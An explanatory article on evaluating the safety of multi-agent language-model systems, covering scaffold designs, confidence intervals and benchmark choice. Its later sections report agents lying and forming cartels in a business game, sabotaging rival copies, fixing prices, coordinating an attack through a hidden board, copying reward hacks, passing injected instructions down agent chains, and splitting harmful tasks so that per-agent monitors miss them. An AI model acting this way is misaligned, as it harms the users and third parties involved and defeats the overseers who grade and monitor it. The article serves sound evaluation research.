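# Safety evaluation of multi-agent language model systems and the reporting of confidence intervals across benchmarks

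## What a multi-agent system is and what a benchmark score estimates

A multi-agent language model system is a program that calls a language model several times for one task, gives the calls different roles or information, and combines their outputs into one result. A call is one exchange in which the model takes in text and returns text. The code and prompts around the model, called the scaffold, determine what text goes into each call and what happens to the output. Developers build scaffolds so that models can search files, run code, check drafts or split a long job into pieces. In a January notice, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, described an AI agent system as having the same two parts, at least one generative model and scaffolding software that equips it with tools for taking actions.

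To evaluate the safety of such a system, an evaluator runs it on a set of test questions and counts how often it behaves acceptably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) points out that most published safety scores come from a model without a scaffold. Many products put the same model inside a scaffold, which can change the text that the model has to answer. Engineers who test agents therefore treat the model and its scaffold as one unit, a rule stated in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. This unit is called a configuration, meaning one exact combination of model versions, scaffold, prompts, tools and sampling settings (which control, for instance, how random the model's choice of words is).

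### One question through four designs

Gringras ran the same test questions through four designs, and following one question through them shows how they differ. This invented example is in the style of BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for social stereotypes: "Robert, aged 78, and Margaret, aged 24, were both in the phone shop. Who had trouble with the new handset?" The options are (A) Robert, (B) Not answerable and (C) Margaret. The passage contains no evidence about who had trouble, so B is correct, and a model that picks A has probably relied on a stereotype about age.

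In a **direct call**, the program sends the model the benchmark's instructions, the passage and the three options. The model returns a letter. It has no tools and no chance to review its answer.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the **ReAct loop**, in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search. The program carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the running text, and the model continues from there. In the paper's notation, a ReAct agent picks each step from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions available to an ordinary agent and L is the set of all possible pieces of language. A thought, which is a step from L, changes nothing in the outside world but stays in the text and can guide later steps.

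The original tools for question answering were three commands for Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of wrong answers by hand. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools, but none when it used the loop. However, reasoning errors made up 47% of the loop's failures, compared with 16% without tools. The loop's reasoning errors included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

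On the phone shop question, a ReAct agent might note that the passage gives two ages but doesn't state who struggled, search the passage for the word "trouble", find nothing further and answer B. It might also answer without using a tool. Gringras gave the models a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, with at most five rounds, and the program called the model again only after a tool call. Of 14,441 runs with the relevant logs, 3,517 (about 24%) contained a tool call. The other runs were in effect direct calls with a longer prompt, which is a good reason to read the logs before attributing a result to the agent.

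An **answerer with a critic** adds a second role. The critic, which in Gringras's version is the same model under different instructions, checks the answerer's draft for unsafe, biased or false content and for sycophancy, meaning agreeing with the user to please them. If the draft answer here is A, the critic should object that the passage does not name anyone, and the answerer may then revise once, to B. But if the passage had said that Robert asked the shop assistant for help, A would be correct, and a critic that objects too readily might lead the answerer to abandon it.

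In **map-reduce delegation**, one call breaks the question into sub-questions, a separate worker call answers each of them, and a final call, the reducer, merges the answers. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, while the reducer receives the original question with its options. For the phone shop, one worker might get "What does the passage tell us about each person?" and another "Who is likelier to struggle with a new handset, someone of 78 or someone of 24?" The second worker receives neither the passage nor option B, so "someone of 78" is a fair reply, but it is misleading when passed to the reducer. Map-reduce lowered safety the most of the three scaffolds in Gringras's measurements, by 7.3 percentage points averaged over four benchmarks, compared with less than one point for each of the other two.

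The table sets out the four designs as Gringras built them.

| Design | Model calls per question | What the calls receive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 1 | The whole question |
| ReAct loop | 1 to 5 | The whole question, plus earlier thoughts and observations |
| Answerer with critic | 2 or 3 | Answerer: the whole question. Critic: the draft to assess |
| Map-reduce | 3 to 5 | Workers: one sub-question each. Reducer: the whole question and the workers' answers |

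Only the critic pipeline and map-reduce are multi-agent systems in the sense used above, because their calls have different roles or contexts and pass messages to one another. A ReAct loop may call the model five times, but it has one role and one growing record. (Gringras keeps the label "multi-agent" for the critic pipeline alone, so anyone comparing figures with that paper has to translate.)

### What a benchmark consists of

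A benchmark has a set of items (single questions or tasks), a protocol for running them and a scoring rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine governments and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), counts every operational choice in the evaluation as part of the protocol: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

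An episode is one complete run of the system on one item. It includes every message the agents exchange, so a map-reduce episode with three workers contains five model calls but yields one score. Running each item of a 250-item benchmark four times produces 1,000 episodes, but they cover only 250 different questions.

The scoring rule assigns a verdict to each episode. It may be based on the final answer, the messages that preceded it, or the system's effects on its environment. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the evaluation should check whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The choice of what to score matters more in multi-agent systems, because a worker can produce something harmful that the reducer leaves out of the final answer. A rule based only on the final answer would score that episode as safe.

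The safe rate is the share of episodes that a benchmark's own rule scores as safe, and these rules have little in common. In Gringras's study, the safe answer to an ambiguous BBQ item is "unknown", and the safe answer to a sycophancy item is the one that resists the user's stated opinion. TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, counts an answer as safe if it is factually correct. For a fourth set, assembled from the benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench, a judge model (a language model that grades outputs) decides whether the system refused the 125 harmful requests and complied with the 375 harmless ones. This rule also penalises over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would score 25%.

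Capability benchmarks have the same parts as safety benchmarks, but they measure how well a system does useful work, such as answering science questions or finishing office tasks. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the industry consortium MLCommons, separates the capability question, "Can the agent do the task?", from the safety questions of whether it will stay within its supported tasks and protect confidential information. The ladder tests capability first, on the reasoning that few people care how well-behaved an agent is if it cannot do the job.

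Because capability and safety tests measure different things, evaluators should also run them differently. A capability test often calls for better prompts and more effort, because a poor prompt can hide what a model is able to do. Many safety tests measure a propensity, which the International Network defines as how likely a system is to behave in certain ways. Their prompts should resemble ordinary use, and tuning them to improve the score would defeat the purpose. The two kinds of test overlap. TruthfulQA is conventionally classed as a safety benchmark, but it scores answers as correct or incorrect, as a capability test does.

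### The standard error and the 95% interval

Suppose a critic pipeline runs once on each of 250 sycophancy items and the rule scores 73 episodes as safe. The safe rate is 73/250, or 29.2%. (Gringras measured a similarly low rate, 33.8%, with direct calls on items of this sort.) Another 250 items of the same kind would give a different count, perhaps 68 or 80. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation in the rate.

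For scores that can only be 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe), the formula takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the true safe rate. A safe episode then lies 1 − p above the average and an unsafe one lies p below it. Safe episodes turn up with probability p and unsafe ones with probability 1 − p, so the average squared distance from the mean, the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and taking the square root returns it to the original units:

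SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The evaluator doesn't know the true p, so they use the observed rate, which gives √(0.292 × 0.708 / 250) = 0.0288, or 2.9 percentage points (pp), the unit for an absolute difference between two percentages.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating a 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. Averages of many independent scores closely follow a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. In the example, 1.96 × 2.88 is 5.6, so the interval is 29.2% plus or minus 5.6 percentage points, or 23.6% to 34.8%.

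The 95% describes the procedure for computing the interval. If someone repeated the study many times, with 250 new items each time, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. There is no way to tell from the data whether a particular interval does.

The interval's width depends mostly on the number of items, but it shrinks only with the square root of that number. Using 1,000 items instead of 250 would halve the margin, to 2.8 pp. The rate itself matters less, since with 250 items the margin is 6.2 pp at a safe rate of 50% and 3.7 pp at 90%. The formula fails at the extremes because it would give a system with no unsafe episodes in 50 a margin of zero. Small samples and rare failures therefore need other methods. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses with the score and giving the number of items. An entry such as "29.2% (2.9%), n = 250" takes little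 space in a table and lets readers calculate the interval.

Miller treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The "true rate" is the rate across that population, and the interval is for that rate. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance that the institute published in February 2026, separates two quantities that evaluators tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. If a system gave the same answer to each item every time, one pass would establish its benchmark accuracy exactly, and 29.2% would need no margin. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain by 5.6 pp, because it might have scored higher or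 lower on a different 250 questions. Most people who read a safety score want to know about questions beyond those in the benchmark, so the wider interval is usually the right one to report.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

The confidence interval accounts for random variation in which items were sampled and, when each item is run once, for randomness in the system's answers. It does not account for any error that would recur if the study were repeated in the same way.

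A wrong scoring rule is the clearest case. While comparing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a gap of 48 pp between two of them on a set of factual questions. The scoring code searched each reply for a single capital letter, and in replies that began "I can determine that..." it mistook the pronoun "I" for the chosen option. The bug affected only one framework, which tended to reply in long sentences, while the other tended to reply with single letters. Reading the raw replies exposed the bug, and once the code accepted only valid option letters, the gap shrank to 15 pp. More data would have made the wrong number look very precise, since a rate near 29% has a margin of only 0.9 pp with 10,000 items.

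A changed configuration can cause a similar problem, sometimes without any change to the scaffold. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them compresses it to save memory. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro after finding that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. A confidence interval computed from those records would have been arithmetically correct, but it would have described the wrong system.

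A benchmark may also be unrepresentative of real use. The International Network distinguishes construct validity, whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, from external validity, whether results from test conditions carry over to real ones. The larger population of questions that Miller assumes is hypothetical. Nobody drew the BBQ items at random from the questions that people put to a deployed system, and most users do not supply three lettered options, one of which is "Not answerable". The confidence interval therefore applies only to questions of the same kind. Judging whether those questions resemble the system's real work requires evidence from outside the benchmark about its users and tasks. Some models also behave differently when the input contains signs of a test. If every item contains such signs, adding more items narrows the interval, but the score may still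 describe behaviour that users never encounter.

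## Choosing what to measure: harms of single agents and harms of groups

Testing each agent separately does not show whether the whole system is safe, because some harms arise only when agents combine their work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign. The group's system split the work into harmless-looking subtasks and passed them to separate Claude agents, so each agent had little reason to refuse its subtask. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) cites the case as an example of safety failing to compose, meaning that a group can lack a safety property that all its members have.

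Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains a controlled example of the same gap. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Over 400 episodes per model, groups built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. The task involves no harm, but it shows that a near-perfect score for a single agent can be a poor guide to how a group will perform.

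The opposite mistake is to blame the group for a failure that one agent would have produced anyway. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four cases in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. A failure is inherited if it stays much the same when the evaluator removes the interaction, amplified if interaction makes it more likely or more severe, and composition-induced if it appears only when agents or steps combine. A failure is structurally multi-agent if, like collusion, it concerns a relation between agents and so has no meaning for a single agent.

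For the first three cases, the evaluator can give the same task to a matched single agent, or cut the link between agents, and see whether the failure persists. For collusion, the evaluator has to keep the group and change the relation between its agents, for example by closing a private channel. The group can also turn out to be safer than the single agent. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models and roles.

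### Four levels of harm

The level at which a harm occurs determines what to count and what to divide by.

| Level | What to count | Denominator | What the final answer can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Harmful answers | All episodes | How the system reached the answer |
| Tool action | Episodes with a forbidden action | All episodes that offered a chance to take it | Files deleted or messages sent along the way |
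| Passage between agents | Agents, messages or runs that the failure reaches | Agents exposed, messages sent or runs started | Harmful content that a later agent removed |
| Conduct of the group | Groups that collude, or agents that copy a behaviour | Separate groups, or agents exposed to the behaviour | Coordination behind outputs that look acceptable one by one |

Even for final answers, the safe rate depends on whether unfinished episodes are counted. Suppose a system runs 250 episodes and returns 180 safe answers and 20 harmful ones, while the other 50 episodes crash or time out. The safe rate is 90% if only completed episodes are counted, but 72% if all episodes are. Multi-agent systems have more points at which a run can stall, so reports should give the number of unfinished episodes alongside the safe rate.

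An agent with tools can refuse in words and still cause damage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that declines to describe malware but runs a command that downloads it. As in the flight-booking example, the score has to be based on what the agent did.

Counting blocked actions can also make a system look safer than it is. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) recommend the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. They describe a study of agents that handled customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The 94% is a share of unsafe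 actions, not of tasks, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the system was nearly fixed. The result comes from one study, which Dantas and colleagues want others to replicate.

Failures that pass between agents create the most confusion about denominators. In an invented example, a chain of four agents processes a document containing a hidden instruction. In 100 runs, the first agent follows the instruction 60 times, the second 30 times and the third 20 times. The fourth agent, which can send email, follows it 12 times, always after the third has passed it on. The "attack success rate" can correctly be reported as 12% of runs, 30.5% of agents (122 of 400) or 60% of the occasions on which the instruction reached the last agent. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of 44 security evaluations computed an attack success rate, but their units and conditions for success differed, so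 the values are not comparable. They recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-run" or "per-message" rate, and reporting each stage when the claim is about spread.

A system's final answer may look harmless even though private information has already reached an agent that should not have it. Harm can also continue after the agent that caused it is removed, for example when other agents read a false statement it left in shared memory. An evaluator can measure this by removing the agent partway through a run and counting how many others still act on the statement. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery from such harm less directly than prevention.

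Harms caused by a group should often be counted per group, not per agent. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Each price looks ordinary alone, so grading one agent's output at a time would miss the collusion. Eight sellers that fix a price are also one case of collusion, so counting them as eight would exaggerate the evidence. Anthropic gives no rate for this test, so it shows that collusion can happen but not how often.

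Agents can behave alike without coordinating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate branches of a software project the same name. Sharing a model and having similar instructions was enough to make them choose alike. An evaluator who suspects collusion should repeat the test with the communication channel closed and with different models in the group. If the behaviour stays the same with the channel closed, a shared habit may explain it, but the pricing game shows that agents can also coordinate through public information.

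### What the existing benchmarks test

Most safety benchmarks test one model or one agent. The table compares some of the best-known of these with newer ones designed for groups of agents, most of them listed in Yang and colleagues' survey.

| Benchmark | Built for | What it tests | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | One model | Replies to harmful questions | Text of the reply |
| AgentHarm | One agent | 110 harmful multi-step tasks, 440 with variations | Task rubrics, partly applied by a judge model |
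| Agent-SafetyBench | One agent | 2,000 cases in 349 interactive environments | Behaviour, graded by a judge model |
| OpenAgentSafety | One agent | 356 tasks with real tools in isolated containers | Rule checks and a judge model |
| PsySafe | Several agents | Risky behaviour linked to harmful personality traits | Conduct of the agents |
| AgentLeak | Several agents | Leaks of private data through internal channels | Full record of the run |
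| NetSafe | Several agents | Effect of the network's shape on the spread of harm | Messages and actions |
| HARP | Several agents | Amplification of harm by interaction | Full record of the run |
| TAMAS | Several agents | Attacks by outsiders, users and member agents | Full record of the run |
| CalBench | Several agents | Privacy while agents coordinate, with no attacker | Full record of the run |

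Single-agent benchmark results show why tools matter. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 48% to 55% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks when testers made no attempt to bypass its safeguards. None of the 16 agents first tested on Agent-SafetyBench scored above 60%. These models are old, but the benchmarks are still useful for checking each component before the evaluator assembles the system.

The multi-agent benchmarks record more of what happens inside a run. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 used the full record, another 20 used the agents' messages or actions, and only two relied on final outputs alone. The benchmarks are weaker on comparisons. Twenty-one of the works studied failures that a single agent could also have, but only six of them included a single-agent run. Of 36 works on effects with no single-agent counterpart, 12 varied the relation they were studying.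 The rest show that a failure occurs in a group, but not whether the interaction contributed to it.

An evaluator should also check that a benchmark fits the system. Group membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works, so they offer little evidence about systems that create new agents as they run or admit agents from other organisations. Yang and colleagues also exclude pipelines of planners and critics that run within a single participant. A small scaffold such as Gringras's critic pipeline may therefore have no suitable multi-agent benchmark, and its evaluator may have to add logging and a single-agent control to an ordinary benchmark.

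### Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent safety benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order. If they did, an evaluator could use just one. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target.

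They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the models' average ranks are all equal. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. With four benchmarks and twelve models, perfect agreement would give the top model a total of 4 and the bottom model a total of 48, while complete disagreement would leave every total at 26. If S is the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their average, m the number of benchmarks and n the number of models, then

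W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Li and colleagues obtained W = 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so the observed agreement is lower than expected by chance. This W corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. The p-value means that unrelated rankings would yield a W at least this high about 94% of the time.

Twelve models and four benchmarks are too few to rule out weak agreement. We should also expect some disagreement, because refusing a harmful user and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills. The benchmarks also differ in their tools, environments and scoring rules, so the check cannot show whether the disagreement comes from the skills or the methods. In practice, a good score on one benchmark is poor evidence about another kind of harm, and an evaluator should choose a test for each harm that is relevant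 to the system. None of the four benchmarks measures interaction between agents, so the result does not show whether multi-agent benchmarks agree.

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026. Nine test behaviour that emerges from interaction between agents. Twenty-four measure safety alone, so a system could do well on them by refusing every task. ClawsBench and AgentBreeder are among the projects that also score usefulness.

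### Laboratories' own tests of agent teams

AI companies publish few tests of groups of agents. Anderson looked for them in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and found basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Claude Opus 5. The only other evaluation was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses and Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this conduct to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The conduct disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

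In one experiment in Anthropic's August study, harmless instructions led to serious harm. Three copies of the same model each had to translate a shared program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. With every model that Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Some agents disabled their rivals' accounts or ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. A test of one agent with one target language would not have revealed this harm, because there would have been no conflict.

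Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended: by force, by all but one agent giving up, by a truce, or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Like grading only a final answer, sorting episodes by their ending can miss what happened earlier. In some Mythos episodes, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this, so an episode can count as a truce despite an earlier attack. Evaluators who care about such attacks should also count the episodes with any sabotage.

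Another experiment tested whether an agent notices a source that lies. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest accounts. As the rate of lying increased, the accuracy of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Using scripted scouts makes the test easy to repeat and isolates the listener's response, but the scouts do not adapt to that response as real agents might. Agents do well on this test by being suspicious, but they do well on the group vote described earlier by listening to a lone dissenter. An evaluator needs both tests, because a change that makes agents more sceptical could improve one score and lower the other.

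Anthropic has also described the safeguards for a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The limits on access fit the advice of Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to test in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm.

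Logs from such safeguards can supply data for a safety test, though the safeguards themselves serve a different purpose. An evaluator could report the share of attempted commands that the classifier blocked, or the number of confirmed violations per run. The share blocked would depend on the classifier's errors and would miss harm that no single command reveals. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that followed each agent separately failed to catch harmful tasks split among several agents. A run with 1,000 agents also counts as only one run of one team, however many commands it contains.

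Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, and in their written reasoning some cited their peers' actions as grounds to continue. Anderson thinks being in a group made the agents behave worse, but cautions that they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Separating peer influence from the agents' prior tendencies requires an experiment that controls what each agent sees.

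### An experiment on the spread of cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such preregistered experiments, with a total of 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A score based on passed tests would therefore count cheating as success and honest work as failure.

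Vaid found that 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected otherwise. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 133 of 408 team agents (33%) cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence, given only to the teams, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed for team agents with an empty file, 4 of 68 did. Comparing only the original solo and team rates would therefore have misattributed an effect of the wording to working in a group.

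Seeing a cheat had a much larger effect, and one example was often enough to lead an agent to cheat. Once the file showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The 94% covers only agents that saw an accepted cheat, so it is not the share of cheaters in an average team. Across ten comparisons with 1,779 agents, the odds of cheating (cheaters divided by non-cheaters) were 119 times as high for agents that saw an accepted cheat as for agents working alone or with an empty file (95% interval 72 to 197).

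| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column varies so much that an evaluator needs an unexposed control group for each model.

Vaid next kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file (34%) still cheated. The reviewer was almost perfect by the usual measure, the share of cheats caught, but that measure omits the effect of leaving a rejected cheat where other agents can read it.

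These results fit two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted label as permission, which would explain why the label matters. The cheat also gives them a method that works where honest code fails, which would explain why they copy it even after a rejection. Vaid found signs of both. When single agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, with no mention of a teammate, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

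Cheating carried over to new work in some settings. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% versus 32%).

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could read six neighbours' latest code, which was unlabelled. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

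That last comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the shared file. Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater, but later agents began cheating on their own, so agents with cheating neighbours may have differed in other ways, such as having spent more rounds on the problem. Agents in a network also influence one another, so 256 of them provide less information than 256 independent agents. In a separate test, agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14% of the time, against 0% with an empty file, so some cheating can start without an example to copy. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the second problem, whereas cheating carried over between problems within a single conversation.

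Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In the networks, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. In a team test with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective when the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the file: 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. Tests of a safeguard should therefore include cases in which the failure has already been approved.

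Vaid recommends testing frontier models in settings where each agent can read what others have submitted and how it was graded. The results support this for coding, but every problem had one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. How an agent responds to others' cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may change with the set-up.

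## Testing the configuration that will be used

A bare model's safety score is a poor guide to how the model will behave in a scaffold. Some scaffolds barely change the average score, but the same scaffold can make one model safer and another less safe. Evaluators therefore need to test the configuration that people will use. The most detailed evidence comes from Gringras, who ran six models through the four designs compared at the start: a direct call, a ReAct loop, an answerer with a critic, and map-reduce.

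### How Gringras compared the four designs

Six models each answered the same 2,617 items in all four designs, giving 62,808 answers. The items were 800 from BBQ, 817 from TruthfulQA, 500 on sycophancy and 500 from XSTest and OR-Bench. Because the model and the items stay the same in each comparison, a systematic difference in the score comes from the scaffold, including the prompts that Gringras wrote for it. The study can't separate the effect of a design from the effect of those prompts.

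Gringras analysed 60,112 of the answers, excluding the 2,000 Gemini answers that came from the wrong model, 625 empty replies, 66 answers stored with the wrong prompt and five that the judge model could not score. The 2,000 Gemini answers were all on sycophancy, so the sycophancy results cover only the other five models.

Gringras preregistered the study, posting the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This makes it harder to choose an analysis for its striking result. The paper also lists departures from the plan: Gringras replaced the planned statistical model, added a sixth AI model, and mistakenly limited scaffolded replies to 1,024 tokens (fragments of words) instead of 2,048. The lower limit could affect the scores, because a reply that is cut off before giving its answer counts as unsafe.

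Gringras preregistered four predictions about particular benchmarks, and only the prediction that a critic would reduce sycophancy held. Gringras also expected no scaffold to affect TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered that score by 19 points. These failed predictions are a good reason to measure a scaffold's effect instead of relying on reasoning to predict it.

### What the average hides

The table gives the safe rate for direct calls and the change in percentage points under each scaffold. The single-benchmark rows compare only answers that have a counterpart in both designs.

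| Test | Direct call | ReAct loop | Answerer with critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four combined | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The 95% intervals for the combined changes, in percentage points, are −1.2 to −0.2 for the ReAct loop, −1.5 to −0.2 for the critic and −8.1 to −6.4 for map-reduce. The first two changes are probably real but fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce gives about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions (1 divided by 0.073), though partly because the workers do not receive the answer options.

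Adding a critic lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1. Someone who saw only the combined row might conclude that the critic makes no practical difference, because the two changes offset each other in a figure that depends on how many items each benchmark contributes.

Models differ as much as benchmarks do. The next table combines the benchmarks for each model, except in the last column.

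| Model | Direct call | ReAct loop | Critic | Map-reduce | Sycophancy items only: direct call, then map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | 49.0%, 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | 34.6%, 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | 42.5%, 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | 32.2%, 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | 11.0%, 29.8% |
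| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No data |

On the same sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes almost cancel in the average, which is why map-reduce seems to have no effect on sycophancy in the first table. Opus leads Llama by 38 points with direct calls, but by only 2.4 under map-reduce. Neither change is likely to be due to chance, because with about 500 items per rate, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 6 points. The other three models all changed by less than that.

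Gringras examined the sub-questions for an explanation. Each sycophancy item describes a user with certain views, and the call that splits up the task sometimes copies those views into the workers' questions. Opus copied them on about half the items, and it resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time on those items and 46.0% of the time on the rest. Llama copied them on only about a quarter of items, and it resisted 12.4% of the time on those and 35.8% on the rest. These results are consistent with workers tailoring their answers to the user's politics when they can read them. However, the comparison does not establish a cause, because a model may copy the views on the same items where it is most inclined to agree.

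### Why a critic can raise one score and lower another

In half of BBQ's items, as in the phone shop example, the passage leaves the answer open and "unknown" is correct. In the other half, the passage states the answer. With a critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the open items and fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the stated ones. A typical model therefore gained about 7 correct answers on 400 open items and lost about 68 on 400 stated ones.

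This probably happens because the critic is instructed to look for bias. When the passage does show that the older customer struggled, the critic mistakes the correct draft for a stereotype, and the answerer changes its answer to "not answerable". BBQ's rule counts that as a failure, but the answer is unhelpful more than biased, so an evaluator should report results separately for items where the passage gives the answer and items where it does not.

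In a follow-up experiment, Gringras tested whether the wording of the review instruction matters. The six models were given 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items, both directly and through three chains of calls. Each chain made the same four calls, but the instruction to check for bias (on BBQ) or common misconceptions (on TruthfulQA) was minimal in one chain, moderate in another and aggressive in the third.

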